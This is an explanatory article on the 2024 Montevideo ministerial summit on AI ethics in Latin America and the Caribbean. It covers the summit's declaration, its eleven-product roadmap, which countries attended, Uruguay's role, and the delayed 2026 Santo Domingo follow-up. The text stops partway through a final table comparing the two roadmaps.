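# The 2024 Montevideo ministerial summit on the ethics of AI in Latin America and the Caribbean

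## How the summit came about, who organised it and who attended

On 3 and 4 October 2024, ministers and senior officials from Latin America and the Caribbean met in Montevideo, Uruguay, for their second summit on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI). The organisers were AGESIC, the digital government agency inside Uruguay's Presidency; UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture; and CAF, the development bank of Latin America and the Caribbean. The delegates approved a political statement, the Ministerial Summit's *Declaration of Montevideo* (2024), and a work plan, the *Roadmap for Ethical Artificial Intelligence for Latin America and the Caribbean 2024-2025* (2024). The roadmap has five lines of action and eleven products, such as studies, guides and training courses.

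Much of the work on these texts came before the summit. A first summit, in Santiago de Chile in October 2023, had created a Working Group of officials, called focal points, who each represent a government. The focal points chose the priorities in the roadmap, and the approved version is dated 2 October, the day before the opening session. CAF's programme, *Second Ministerial Summit on Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Latin America* (2024), set aside an hour and three quarters on the second morning for countries to present their progress and priorities, followed by forty minutes for the roadmap and a quarter of an hour to approve the declaration and agree where to meet next. That timetable left ministers little time to negotiate the texts they had come to endorse. Panels on public policy, regulation, business, work and climate change took up most of the remaining time.

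### Other declarations with the same name

At least three other texts on digital policy are known as the "Montevideo Declaration", and none comes from this series of summits.

Governments adopted the earliest in November 2022, at a ministerial conference of eLAC, the region's digital agenda. ECLAC, the UN's economic commission for the region, acts as eLAC's secretariat. Representatives of 13 member countries attended, according to ECLAC's *Report of the Eighth Ministerial Conference on the Information Society* (2023). In their declaration, "Building together in the digital age", they adopted a digital agenda for the following two years.

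The second text came from scientists, who presented it at Khipu, a Latin American meeting on AI held from 6 to 10 March 2023 at the engineering faculty of Uruguay's Universidad de la República (KHIPU, 2025). Fundación Vía Libre (2023), a digital rights foundation, reported that more than 100 specialists were calling on governments and companies to put AI at the service of people and to take account of Latin America's own problems. This text did influence the ministerial process. The governments that met in Santiago later that year cited it as a basis for two passages of their declaration. In one, on the region's place in the AI industry, they objected to treating Latin Americans as mere suppliers of raw data and low-value manual labelling.

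Members of parliament and parliamentary representatives from nine countries adopted the most recent text on 24 March 2026. Uruguay's Chamber of Representatives and the UN's Internet Governance Forum had convened them. The text, which appears in the Internet Governance Forum's *4ª Cumbre Parlamentaria Regional sobre el Futuro de la Gobernanza Digital* (2026), sets up a platform for the region's legislators to cooperate on digital governance.

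### The UNESCO Recommendation and the readiness assessment

The ministerial summits are based on the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which UNESCO's member states adopted on 23 November 2021. The entry *Declaración de Montevideo* in the OECD's database of AI policies describes the Recommendation as a global framework of values, principles and policy actions. It covers the whole life cycle of an AI system. It is not a treaty, and states apply it voluntarily.

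The principles of UNESCO's Recommendation include proportionality and the avoidance of harm, safety, non-discrimination, privacy, human oversight, transparency, and responsibility for what a system does. They are broad enough for governments with very different laws to accept, so each government has to work out what they require in practice. UNESCO offers two tools for that work. The Ethical Impact Assessment is for examining the effects of AI systems. The Readiness Assessment Methodology, or RAM, uses a questionnaire to assess how prepared a country is to apply the Recommendation, including its laws, institutions and skills. The office of Uruguay's president has described the RAM more loosely, as a measurement of states' "maturity" in AI.

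The RAM is especially useful to a regional process because countries assessed by the same method can be compared. In the Montevideo Declaration, the ministers expressed interest in carrying it out in every country of the region to produce a regional diagnosis. UNESCO (2024) counted 18 assessments under way in Latin America and the Caribbean that October. Each assessment describes a country's current situation and recommends next steps, which the government is not obliged to follow.

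### From the letter of intent to Montevideo

The plan for a regional body predates the summits. On 26 May 2022 Sergio Díaz-Granados, CAF's executive president, and Gabriela Ramos, then UNESCO's deputy head for social and human sciences, signed a letter of intent to apply the Recommendation in the region. The two organisations pledged to create a Regional AI Ethics Council of national and local governments (CAF, 2022). The council would develop methodologies, guidelines and training programmes to help governments apply the Recommendation.

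Seventeen months later, governments met in Santiago on 23 and 24 October 2023 and took a more cautious step. Mediabanco (2023) reported 18 countries at the opening, while InvestChile, the Chilean investment agency, put the number at 20 in *Chile leads regional initiative on ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2023). In the summit's *Declaración de Santiago* (2023), the governments approved a Working Group "con miras a" (with a view to) setting up an intergovernmental AI council for Latin America and the Caribbean, but they set no date for creating the council.

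Chile was to lead the group and call a working meeting in the first half of 2024, and each country agreed to appoint a focal point. The governments also agreed to consider asking UNESCO and CAF to support the group for two years.

They argued for acting together partly because of the region's weak position abroad. Developing countries, they wrote, had been absent from or poorly represented in the bodies that coordinate and govern technology worldwide. They argued that Latin American and Caribbean countries could gain from coordinating their positions on AI, with the aim of making their own decisions about how to develop and use it. The declaration also proposed shared computing infrastructure as a practical way to cooperate, which matters to countries that cannot easily pay for large data centres alone.

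Before the second summit, Colombia held its own ministerial meeting in Cartagena on 8 and 9 August 2024. The resulting *Declaración de Cartagena de Indias para la Gobernanza* (2024), published by Colombia's ICT ministry (MinTIC), names 17 countries and deals with AI ecosystems, education and governance. Its signatories wanted to contribute to the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation that was due for adoption that September. They credited Santiago with starting the existing process and expected Montevideo to consolidate the various efforts. They also recognised the value of standardised diagnoses, naming the RAM and a similar assessment from the UN Development Programme.

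Cuba entered a reservation to the paragraph that acknowledged the support of international organisations, saying that some of them do not represent every country in the region. The paragraph covers CAF, UNESCO, the European Union, the Inter-American Development Bank, the Organization of American States and ECLAC. Cuba did not specify which organisations it meant.

### What UNESCO and CAF contribute, and why they wanted a regional process

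UNESCO supplies the common standard and the diagnostic method, while CAF provides policy guidance and finance. CAF's practical guide to designing AI policies covers what it calls "enablers", the conditions a government needs before it can carry out a policy. At Cartagena, Rodrigo Peñailillo, CAF's representative in Colombia, presented the guide and work on financial instruments for national and subnational AI projects (CAF, 2024). Both organisations offered to act as technical secretariat for the Working Group and to support the roadmap with expertise and money.

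UNESCO and CAF each gave their own reasons for the partnership in 2022. Ramos wanted to advance ethical AI technologies and expected the alliance to be "truly transformative for the region". Díaz-Granados said new tools would improve public administration, so long as they met ethical criteria. A regional format also has practical advantages for both organisations. UNESCO's standard is voluntary and depends on governments adopting it, and a standing group lets UNESCO work with many of them at once. CAF finances development, and its AI projects are more likely to succeed where governments have policies and institutions to manage them.

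The roadmap adds the more specific purpose of guiding and prioritising the technical support that UNESCO and CAF provide. This gives governments a say in what the two organisations work on. It also makes the programme dependent on what they can fund, since the focal points considered the availability of technical assistance when they selected the products.

### Why Uruguay was a natural host

Uruguay was an understandable choice of host because it already had an agency with a legal mandate on AI, and that agency was already working with both of the other organisers. In their declaration, the ministers thanked Uruguay but did not explain why the summit was held there.

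AGESIC wrote a strategy for AI in digital government in 2020. Article 74 of Law 20.212, of 6 November 2023, then gave it the wider task of designing and developing a national strategy, based on international standards, for both the public and private sectors. In June 2024 the agency sent parliament recommendations on regulating AI, which covered institutions and governance; ethics, human rights and democracy; and responsible innovation.

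AGESIC had begun revising the 2020 strategy in June 2023, before the new law. The Government of Uruguay's *Mesa de diálogo "Inteligencia Artificial"* (2023) records discussions on 28 June and 6 July with public bodies, companies, universities and civil society groups. AGESIC's director, Hebert Paguas, opened the first day alongside officials from CAF and UNESCO, and staff from all three organisations ran the discussion groups. Participants wanted measurable goals and named bodies responsible for each action. One civil society representative asked for a policy that would survive changes of government.

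The Government of Uruguay's resulting *Estrategia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial del Uruguay 2024* runs to 2030 and covers governance, capacities and sustainable development. More than 300 people contributed to it, and CAF and UNESCO provided technical cooperation. The text mentions the regional digital agenda of November 2024, so AGESIC must have completed it after the summit. Uruguay had also applied the RAM, and the organisers scheduled a presentation of the results for the summit's first day.

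Uruguay's personal data law, Law 18.331, dates from 2008 and applies to public and private bodies. A change in October 2022 empowered the data protection authority to set criteria and procedures for certain automated processing of personal data. Uruguay therefore had a regulator with some authority over automated decisions before it had a national AI strategy.

In its strategy, the Government of Uruguay reports that the country ranks first in Latin America in the UN's 2024 index of digital government and third in the Latin American AI Index, behind Brazil and Chile. These indices measure different things, and a government is likely to pick the ones that flatter it. But the government also acknowledges that the size of Uruguay's economy and national budget makes it hard to secure the infrastructure that AI requires.

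Uruguay also had experience of this kind of diplomacy because it chaired eLAC from 2022 to 2024. AGESIC and Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence coordinated eLAC's working group on AI, so the two countries had worked together on AI before Uruguay took over the ministerial Working Group from Chile at Montevideo.

A new government took office in Uruguay in March 2025 under President Yamandú Orsi, and by June Daniel Mordecki had replaced Paguas as head of AGESIC. The resolution that sent Mordecki to a UNESCO forum in Bangkok still presented Uruguay as a regional leader on AI and cited its presidency of the Working Group (Presidencia de Uruguay, 2025). Virginia Pardo, who directs AGESIC's information society area, as she did under the previous government, travelled with him.

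The main policies stayed in place too. In a 2025 presentation for the International Telecommunication Union, AGESIC listed the strategy process, the recommendations to parliament, a public-sector committee, an observatory of AI in the state, and Article 75 of Law 20.212, which provides for controlled testing environments. Uruguay also kept its regional role after the change of government. A further resolution from the Presidencia de Uruguay (2026) shows that the country still chaired the Working Group in June 2026, when it sent Pardo to the third summit for the handover to the Dominican Republic. Neither the presentation nor the resolutions show how much of the national strategy AGESIC has carried out.

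### Who attended

It is unclear how many countries attended the Montevideo summit. Neither the declaration nor the roadmap lists them. The OECD's *AI initiatives from The United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization* lists 15 countries after the word "include", so there may have been others. Dominican Today's *Dominican Republic to host third AI Ethics Ministerial Summit* (2024) mentions "20 countries present". *2nd UNESCO Ministerial Summit*, an article by Telefónica, a telecommunications company that took part, gives a figure of more than 20. Neither article lists the countries, so the OECD's 15 is the best-supported minimum.

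The table compares the OECD's list with the countries named in the Cartagena declaration. It also gives the most senior government representative listed as a speaker in CAF's programme for Montevideo, though being listed does not prove that the person attended.

| Country | Cartagena, August 2024 | OECD list for Montevideo | Most senior government speaker on the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | Yes | No | Undersecretary of information technologies |
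| Brazil | Yes | Yes | Coordinator of digital transformation, science ministry |
| Chile | Yes | Yes | Minister of science |
| Colombia | Yes | Yes | Vice minister of digital transformation |
| Costa Rica | Yes | No | None |
| Cuba | Yes | Yes | None |
| Curaçao | Yes | Yes | None |
| Dominican Republic | Yes | Yes | Head of the government ICT office |
| Ecuador | Yes | Yes | Vice minister of ICT |
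| El Salvador | No | Yes | Director in the Presidency's innovation secretariat |
| Guatemala | Yes | No | None |
| Guyana | Yes | No | Director of recruitment, education ministry |
| Honduras | Yes | Yes | Coordinator in the science secretariat |
| Jamaica | No | Yes | Head of the Broadcasting Commission |
| Mexico | No | Yes | Ambassador for emerging technologies |
| Panama | Yes | Yes | Head of legal advice, science secretariat |
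| Paraguay | Yes | Yes | Director in the ICT ministry |
| Peru | Yes | Yes | Undersecretary for digital services |
| Suriname | Yes | No | None |
| Uruguay | Yes | Yes | Vice president |

Twelve countries appear on both lists. Argentina, Costa Rica, Guatemala, Guyana and Suriname took part in Cartagena but are missing from the OECD's list for Montevideo, while El Salvador, Jamaica and Mexico appear only on the OECD's list. However, officials from Argentina and Guyana were on the Montevideo programme. If both countries attended, the number of identifiable countries rises to 17, still short of the Dominican figure. A country's absence from the list is weak evidence that it disagreed with the declaration. It may have stayed away, attended without joining the declaration, or been left out of the OECD's summary.

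Chile's science minister, Aisén Etcheverry, was the only minister with a named speaking slot on the programme. Most other governments sent vice ministers, agency heads or directors. More ministers may have attended, but the organisers published no names for the "ministerial dialogue" on the second morning. Cartagena seems to have drawn a more senior group. CAF counted 22 ministers and 10 other ministerial authorities there. It said they came from 15 countries, although the declaration names 17.

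Legislators from Chile, Colombia and Uruguay were also due to speak, as were officials from the OAS, ECLAC and the US State Department. Companies had their own session on the first afternoon. Half of it was for entrepreneurs and technology firms, including the chipmaker Nvidia. The other half was for UNESCO's Business Council, a group of companies co-chaired by Microsoft and Telefónica. Salesforce, Lenovo and the mobile industry association GSMA also took part in that half. According to UNESCO, the council's members called on governments and businesses to work together to train people in digital skills and help them find work, and offered their own training platforms and tools to help.

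## What the declaration and the roadmap commit governments to

The Montevideo Declaration and the Roadmap 2024–2025 commit governments to keep cooperating and to develop eleven products, while leaving each government free to decide its own AI laws. The declaration's eleven preamble paragraphs set out the ministers' shared views on AI. Most of its eight paragraphs of decisions concern the regional process, such as who leads it, how often ministers meet and which work plan they follow. That plan is the roadmap, a separate document of about ten pages.

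### Human rights, national powers and digital sovereignty

In the opening paragraph of the Montevideo Declaration, the ministers reaffirmed the region's commitment to AI that respects and protects human rights, fundamental freedoms, the rule of law and democracy. They also wanted to foster innovation and inclusive, sustainable technological progress. They did not list the rights most at risk or explain how a government should check whether an AI system infringes them.

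Later in the declaration, the ministers emphasised each country's power to set policies that suit its own interests, priorities, circumstances, internal rules and international commitments. The Spanish text uses the word "potestad", which usually means the legal authority of a public body, so the ministers were asserting a right to decide.

In the same paragraph, they qualified that right by saying that countries should not ignore the importance of regional and global governance and should cooperate to reduce AI's risks, particularly to the enjoyment of human rights. The reference to international commitments also matters because a state that has ratified a human rights treaty must still comply with it when making AI policy. Governments therefore share human rights as an aim, and each chooses how to pursue it.

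"Digital sovereignty" appears once in the declaration, near the end of the preamble, where the ministers described the roadmap as a way to strengthen "the digital sovereignty of our region". They did not define the term, which people generally use for control over data, infrastructure and technology. They also applied it to the whole region, although each country has the power to make its own policy. Regional sovereignty is compatible with that power if it means depending less on foreign computing and technology, but would be harder to reconcile with it if it meant common rules for every country, which the declaration does not contain. The roadmap does not use the term, but its plans for computing infrastructure and data deal with the same concerns.

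The preamble ends with a promise to "continue working" on the priority challenges in the roadmap, and a government could keep that promise just by staying involved.

### What the ministers decided

Each of the eight decision paragraphs begins with a verb. Some are verbs for creating or changing something, while others only express recognition or thanks.

| Subject | Verb in English and Spanish | Effect |
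|---|---|---|
| Roadmap | Approve (*aprobar*) | Adopts the work plan |
| Five priority areas | Include (*incluir*) | Confirms the subjects that the plan covers |
| Working Group | Consolidate (*consolidar*) | Makes the group a permanent forum and gives it tasks |
| Ministerial summit | Establish (*establecer*) | Makes the summit an annual meeting |
| National focal points | Acknowledge (*reconocer*) | Credits their work and renews the commitment to the process |
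| UNESCO and CAF | Thank (*agradecer*) | Welcomes their support and their offer to continue it |
| Chile and Uruguay | Thank and entrust (*agradecer*, *encomendar*) | Passes leadership of the group to Uruguay |
| Summit organisers | Thank (*agradecer*) | Expresses thanks only |

The ministers approved the roadmap as a way to strengthen regional dialogue on governance and build the capacity to use AI. They did not promise to adopt any studies or guides that came out of it.

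Governments gave the Working Group three tasks: writing its own terms of reference, coordinating work on the roadmap and proposing later revisions. Terms of reference normally cover matters such as a group's membership, duties and decision-making. The Working Group was already a year old, so the instruction implies that it had been operating without agreed terms. The roadmap is slightly confusing about whether the group already existed, because it says the group would define its terms "once established" but also credits the Santiago summit with creating it.

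The ministers wanted to use the annual summits to discuss regional AI policy and check progress on the roadmap, but the declaration gives no date or host for the next one. They asked Uruguay to continue the group's work and settle the procedures needed to advance the roadmap. They did not say how long Uruguay would lead the group.

UNESCO and CAF's role as technical secretariat has a weaker basis in the text, because the ministers thanked them for offering to continue supporting the group in that role but did not formally appoint them. The arrangement has no time limit, unlike the two years of support that governments considered at Santiago, so it lasts as long as UNESCO and CAF are willing to provide it.

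Neither text is legally binding, so a government that never joined a subgroup or used a product would break no legal obligation under either. The declaration has no penalties or complaints procedure, and it lacks the provisions for ratification and entry into force that treaties normally contain. Levy Daniel (2025), in *Regional cooperation crucial for AI safety and governance in Latin America*, writes that the region's initiatives generally do not require countries to regulate in a particular way and have no mechanism to ensure that governments follow the principles they have adopted. Muñoz (2024), in *Inteligencia artificial*, contrasts the region's mostly declaratory initiatives with the European Union's AI Act, a binding law with detailed arrangements for supervision.

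### How Montevideo differs from Santiago

The Santiago Declaration of 2023 was mainly a statement of principles. Many of its eleven proclamations are about what countries should promote or treat as important. For example, governments agreed to start analysing whether they needed new legal frameworks for AI. They also called for better governance of the data used to train AI systems and supported the shared use of computing infrastructure.

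At Montevideo, the ministers approved an operational roadmap and made no list of proclamations like the one from Santiago. Several of the Santiago aims have counterparts in the roadmap. It includes a survey of the region's AI rules, a method for designing new ones, recommendations on training data and a study of the demand for computing power. These items are more specific than the proclamations, and it is easier to tell whether they have been produced.

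Other concerns from Santiago have no product of their own in the roadmap. Governments had prioritized monitoring AI's effects on workers and considering ways to protect them, but both products in the roadmap's line on work deal with skills and training. Governments had also described due diligence, meaning efforts to identify and prevent or repair harm caused by AI, as part of a minimum ethical framework for public bodies and private companies. None of the eleven products is specifically about due diligence by companies, although a method for designing regulation could cover it.

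The intergovernmental AI council planned at Santiago is also missing from the Montevideo Declaration and the roadmap. The ministers described the Working Group as a space for permanent dialogue and did not mention a successor to it. They did not announce that they had abandoned the council or explain why they left it out.

### Governance and regulation

The governance line of the roadmap has three products, more than any of the other four. The roadmap calls for AI regulation to be fully compatible with international human rights law, consistent with the principles in the region's existing laws, and suited to each country's circumstances.

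The roadmap names the UNESCO Recommendation only once, in connection with annual reports, although Muñoz writes that the roadmap derives almost entirely from it. For regional discussions on governance, the roadmap lists resolutions from the UN General Assembly, the UN Human Rights Council and the International Telecommunication Union, as well as national bills.

Product 1.1 is a survey of current AI rules in Latin America and the Caribbean, how they are changing, and the related governance mechanisms. Its findings would inform regional discussions and later roadmaps.

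Product 1.2 is a method for designing proposals to regulate AI and for supervising compliance with the resulting rules. The roadmap does not name an author for the method, but under its general arrangements governments and the Working Group would lead the work, a subgroup of interested countries could take it forward, and UNESCO and CAF would provide expertise and money. Governments would use the method, and UNESCO and CAF would help countries apply it on request.

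Suppose a health ministry wanted to regulate AI systems that help doctors make diagnoses. Its officials could use the survey of existing rules to see what neighbouring countries had done, then apply the method to their own proposal, with help from UNESCO and CAF if they requested it. The ministry would end up with a draft proposal and a plan for supervising compliance. The government and legislature would still have to decide whether to turn the draft into law. The roadmap does not list the method's steps, so its drafters would have to work out what officials should do at each stage.

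Two countries could use the same method and reach very different results, because it would not oblige either to change course. Muñoz describes a Brazilian bill that would classify AI systems by risk and require impact assessments for high-risk ones. Levy Daniel reported in February 2025 that Argentina's government was encouraging a lack of regulation to attract investors. Even a government that wanted to regulate might have no suitable body to carry out its plan, because the region lacks specialised institutions for supervision, according to Muñoz.

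Product 1.2 also includes annual reports on how the region is using tools such as the RAM and UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment. The reports would show which governments had used the tools, but producing them is a separate task from writing the method.

Product 1.3 of the roadmap is a coordination mechanism on AI-amplified disinformation. The Working Group would convene a subgroup of the national institutions involved, which the roadmap does not name. Members would exchange good practices and develop joint initiatives, with a special focus on elections and on protecting democratic institutions. An electoral authority, for example, might learn how its counterpart in another country responded to a fake recording of a candidate. The roadmap gives the subgroup no power to investigate disinformation campaigns or order platforms to remove content.

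### Work, vulnerable groups, the environment and infrastructure

In the line on skills and the future of work, the drafters cited an OECD study that put more than 25% of the region's jobs at risk of replacement by automation, compared with an OECD average of 14%. The study dates from 2020, before generative AI came into wide use, and the drafters noted that the figure leaves out jobs that AI might create. They proposed two products:

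- Product 2.1 is a framework of the skills that people need to use AI safely and responsibly. The authors could write a new framework or adapt an existing one, working with technical teams from interested countries. Governments could then include it in their national strategies for digital literacy.
- Product 2.2 is a series of workshops for government leaders and decision makers. The aim is to help them understand AI and decide when to use it in the policies they manage. Completing this product means holding the workshops as well as designing them.

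The line on vulnerable groups addresses how biased AI systems can worsen existing inequality. Product 3.1 combines a regional forum on gender and AI with a practical guide to gender mainstreaming, which means considering a policy's effects on women and men at every stage. The guide is for decision makers and officials who work on digital policy.

Product 3.2 is a regional study of racism and discrimination, focusing on biases and the use of AI in public security. It would examine how gender, ethnicity and socioeconomic status combine to make people more vulnerable. This is one of the more politically sensitive subjects in the roadmap because it concerns how governments use AI on their own populations. However, the description calls only for a study and does not mention limits on police use. The roadmap also calls for protecting children, young people and older people, but neither product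 in this line is specifically about them.

On the environment, the roadmap calls for a guide and a study. Product 4.1 is a practical guide for governments on how AI can help with disaster risks, environmental monitoring, ecosystem restoration, natural resources and energy. It would include examples and lessons from experience. Product 4.2 is a study of the risks from AI's water and electricity use and its greenhouse gas emissions, and it must also cover ways to reduce the damage, including more efficient models. The introduction to this line of work calls for an analysis of the whole life cycle of AI models, "from their manufacture to their final disposal". The product description refers only to the use and development of AI, so a study could satisfy it without covering disposal.

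The roadmap's infrastructure line responds to a shortage of computing power. The roadmap cites the Latin American AI Index on weak investment in cloud computing and a scarcity of computing centres. It considers high-performance computing vital because countries need it to process large amounts of data and build AI systems. But product 5.1 is a study of current and future demand for this infrastructure. It would identify existing regional projects, the conditions for sharing computing centres and possible ways to finance them. The study would give governments better information for investment decisions, but the roadmap does not commit them to build anything.

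Product 5.2 of the roadmap is a set of guidelines for national policies on the data used to train algorithms. The guidelines should help countries make data available for training while strictly respecting human rights, privacy, intellectual property and copyright. These aims can conflict, and the roadmap leaves that problem to the people who write the guidelines. For example, medical records may be useful for training a diagnostic system but contain information that patients want to keep private.

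Most of the eleven products are documents. The main exceptions are the workshops, the disinformation subgroup and the forum on gender. Whether the documents affect people's lives depends on what each government does with them.

### Deadlines, follow-up and missing details

The roadmap sets a 12-month period for implementation. Working subgroups would carry out the different lines of action and involve interested countries. A timetable would set out the scope of each product, the intermediate milestones and the parties involved, and could not exceed 12 months unless the participants agreed to an exception.

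The drafters made one exception to the 12-month horizon, stating in a footnote that the data governance recommendations would take longer. They gave neither a reason nor a new deadline. Governments kept the 12-month horizon and the same five lines for the 2026–2027 roadmap, according to the OECD policy database entry *Santo Domingo Declaration* (2026).

The Working Group must review progress every six months, so a 12-month plan would have about two reviews. The English text has "biannual", which can be misread as every two years, but the Spanish version, *Hoja de Ruta de Inteligencia Artificial Ética* (2024), has "seguimiento semestral" (six-monthly monitoring). The group would also review the roadmap itself and present the results to ministers at later summits for their support and endorsement.

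This gives ministers a regular opportunity to ask why a product is late. But the Working Group would be checking work that it also leads, and the roadmap does not provide for an outside reviewer or require the group to publish its progress reviews. The roadmap does provide for countries' AI policies, programmes and projects to appear in UNESCO's online Global AI Ethics and Governance Observatory. Readers could use it to compare national policies, but they would not necessarily learn from it whether the regional products were on schedule.

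The roadmap also has no budget. UNESCO and CAF are to provide financial support, but the text gives no total, no cost for any product and no contribution from governments. This makes it hard to judge whether the plan was realistic, because a detailed study of computing demand across the region could require much more money and staff than a short guide based on existing research.

The approved text does not name a country responsible for any product. It makes governments and the Working Group collectively responsible, so no particular government has to answer for a delay. The subgroups could have named those responsible later, since the timetable was supposed to identify the parties involved.

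The roadmap sets no measures of success either, such as how many officials should attend the workshops or how many countries should use the regulation method. The Working Group could count the skills framework as finished once it was written, even if no government included it in a national strategy.

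## What was done after Montevideo

Governments continued the process after Montevideo, but they did not keep their promise to meet again within a year, and it is unclear how many of the eleven products they completed. Uruguay led the Working Group until June 2026, when delegates met in Santo Domingo, adopted a new declaration and approved a second roadmap. The best-documented progress was in national readiness assessments, many of which had begun before the summit.

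### The Working Group under Uruguay

Uruguay led the Working Group for almost 21 months, compared with about a year for Chile. The ministers at Montevideo had set no end date for Uruguay's term, and it stayed in the post until the handover at the next summit, which was held later than planned.

Under the roadmap, the group should have reviewed progress around April and October 2025. It does not appear to have published those reviews or its terms of reference, but the roadmap did not require it to. The Presidencia de Uruguay cited the country's leadership of the group in a June 2025 resolution, but neither that resolution nor its June 2026 one mentions the group's terms of reference, subgroups or six-monthly reviews. This omission is weak evidence that the group was inactive, because the purpose of both resolutions was to authorise official travel.

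Preparatory work appears to have continued. The 2026 resolution announced in advance that delegates would adopt the Santo Domingo Declaration and approve a roadmap for 2026–2027, so the drafting was probably well under way before they arrived. The Montevideo Declaration had given the Working Group the job of proposing revisions to the roadmap.

According to the same resolution, the summit's organisers paid for the flight and accommodation of Virginia Pardo, the AGESIC director who represented Uruguay, which chaired the group. The Uruguayan state paid her a travel allowance of US$279.45.

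### What became of the eleven products

The 12 months that the Roadmap 2024–2025 allowed for most of its products ended in early October 2025.

In the Santo Domingo Declaration, according to the OECD's summary, the governments valued the results of the first roadmap and said it had enabled progress in developing regional instruments for AI governance. The summary does not name any instruments, and progress in developing them does not mean that any were finished. The governments also presented the second roadmap as a move from planning to active implementation. This implies that much of the work since Montevideo was still planning, although they had called the first roadmap "accionable" (actionable) there.

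Product 1.1, the survey of the region's AI rules, matters more than most of the products because governments wanted its findings to inform later roadmaps. UNESCO and CAF do not appear to have published it. A draft may have circulated among the focal points, or another organisation may have done the research. But without a public version, outsiders cannot check the findings or tell whether they influenced the second roadmap.

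The status of product 1.2, the method for designing AI regulation, is also uncertain. In an interview in SciDev.Net's *Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap* (2026), Gisselle Burbano, who heads UNESCO's work on AI ethics in Latin America from its Montevideo office, said she expected the new roadmap to produce practical tools for designing and evaluating regulatory frameworks. Governments had already promised something similar in 2024. She may have meant additions to a finished method, or the method may not have been completed.

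### More countries published readiness assessments

The annual reports promised under product 1.2 were meant to cover the national RAM assessments. There is better evidence on these assessments in Globethics' *Una gobernanza de la IA justa, soberana e inclusiva* (2026), a position paper that draws on consultations with 30 civil society organisations and academic institutions. The figures come from an index by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group.

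Eight countries published RAM reports between April 2025 and the completion of the 2026 index: Antigua and Barbuda, Colombia, Cuba, Curaçao, Ecuador, Jamaica, Paraguay and Peru. Brazil, Chile, Costa Rica, the Dominican Republic, Mexico and Uruguay had already completed theirs. UNESCO had counted 18 assessments as under way in October 2024. The total of 14 completed is also well short of the ministers' aim of covering every country in the region.

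Seven of the eight newer reports came from countries on the OECD's list for Montevideo. Of the 15 countries on that list, only El Salvador, Honduras and Panama are missing from Globethics' count. The summit may have encouraged governments to finish and publish their assessments, but the overlap does not show this, because governments already working with UNESCO were also more likely to attend.

To produce the regional diagnosis that ministers wanted, someone would have to compare the national reports and track changes from year to year, which was the purpose of the annual reports. Governments would also have to act on the findings. Globethics urged those that had finished their assessments to publish the results and carry out the recommendations, starting with stronger institutions, data governance and training for public servants.

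### The third summit took place almost nine months late

The 20 countries taking part at Montevideo unanimously chose the Dominican Republic to host the third summit, according to Diario Digital's *Soluciones digitales éticas liderarán el encuentro regional*. Bartolomé Pujals, then director of OGTIC, the Dominican government's technology office, proposed both a session where countries would demonstrate their own systems and a portfolio of cooperation to help them adopt one another's best practices. He also wanted the summit to cover interoperability (the ability of different systems to exchange data) and the creation of an AI model in Dominican Spanish.

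Six months later, in April 2025, Diario Digital's *Embajadora Veloz lidera participación activa en educación, cultura y ciencia* (2025) reported that the plan was still to meet that October. Dominican Today's *Santo Domingo to host regional summit on AI ethics in October 2025* (2025), published on 15 September, gave the exact dates as 2 and 3 October. A meeting then would have kept the promise of an annual summit almost to the day. It would also have coincided with the end of the roadmap's 12 months, a natural time for ministers to ask what was finished.

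The summit instead took place on 25 and 26 June 2026. The organisers do not appear to have publicly explained the change, even though the October dates had been announced less than three weeks before the planned opening.

The Dominican Republic also postponed the Tenth Summit of the Americas, a separate diplomatic meeting, and the two delays are easy to confuse. Dominican Today's *MIREX announces postponement of Summit of the Americas* (2025) reported the decision on 4 November 2025. The foreign ministry cited the challenges to dialogue in the hemisphere and recent severe weather in the Caribbean. Its announcement came a month after the planned dates of the AI summit and does not explain why the AI summit had not taken place.

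The delay weakened the main check on the roadmap, because ministers were supposed to follow up on the Working Group's progress at the summits. From October 2025 to June 2026, the roadmap's original 12 months were over and governments had not yet approved a successor.

### The Santo Domingo Declaration

More than 20 countries took part in the third summit, according to SciDev.Net and Fernández's *República Dominicana aprobará en los próximos días su Código de Ética* (2026). OGTIC organised the summit with CAF and UNESCO. The following week, UNESCO said in a statement, *Latin America and the Caribbean Consolidate a Regional Roadmap* (2026), that its member states had agreed on concrete priorities and strengthened "the regional cooperation architecture".

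The governments at Santo Domingo established the Working Group as a permanent coordination body to monitor the new roadmap, update its products periodically and coordinate with other regional and international networks. The ministers at Montevideo had already made the group permanent but called it a space for dialogue, so the newer wording puts more emphasis on its responsibility for getting the work done.

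Governments also renewed the promise to hold a summit every year. They intend to use the meetings to review progress and approve new initiatives.

The declaration singles out disinformation, fair access to technology and AI's environmental impact as problems to address in line with international human rights norms. The ministers at Montevideo had used the word "sovereignty" to describe one purpose of their roadmap. Federico Lecumberry, a machine learning professor in Uruguay, told SciDev.Net that the word is missing from the new agreement.

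On the summit's first day, Fernández reported that the host government had announced it planned to approve an AI ethics code by decree within days. The code would regulate how the public sector develops, buys and uses AI. Such a decree would be closer to what UNESCO says it wants from the process, since Burbano told SciDev.Net that the number of countries with concrete policies matters more than the number of documents.

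The "Declaración Ministerial de Santo Domingo" of October 2026 has a very similar name to another text from the same city, but it does not belong to the series of summits on AI ethics. It came from a ministerial meeting on digital government in the Americas, which the Presidencia de la República Dominicana's *La República Dominicana será sede de la IX Reunión Ministerial* (2026) had announced for 1 and 2 October. More than 20 countries approved this declaration too, according to Despertar Matinal's *Más de 20 naciones aprueban la Declaración Ministerial de Santo Domingo* (2026).

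### What the Roadmap 2026–2027 adds

The most prominent new product under the same five lines of action is a Regional Group of Disinformation and AI Specialists. Its technical specialists, academics and representatives of international organisations will monitor disinformation, gather evidence and develop tools for a coordinated response.

The new group of specialists is a change from product 1.3 of the first roadmap, which relied on a subgroup of national institutions. It is unclear whether that subgroup ever met. Specialists may be better placed to study how false content spreads, but the new group will still need national institutions, such as electoral authorities, for its advice to have any effect, because they have legal powers that specialists lack.

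The roadmap also includes a playbook for responding rapidly to disinformation incidents. Such playbooks normally set out who should act, in what order and with what information. This one could be useful in the last days before an election, when officials have little time to work out a procedure.

The table matches the eleven original products with the new ones that the OECD and SciDev.Net describe. Both sources give only examples, so "none named" does not mean that governments dropped the subject.

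| Product in the 2024–2025 roadmap | Related product in the 2026–2027 roadmap |
|---|---|
| 1.1 Survey of AI rules | None named |
| 1.2 Method for designing regulation | None named |
| 1.3 Coordination on disinformation | Regional group of specialists; rapid-response playbook |
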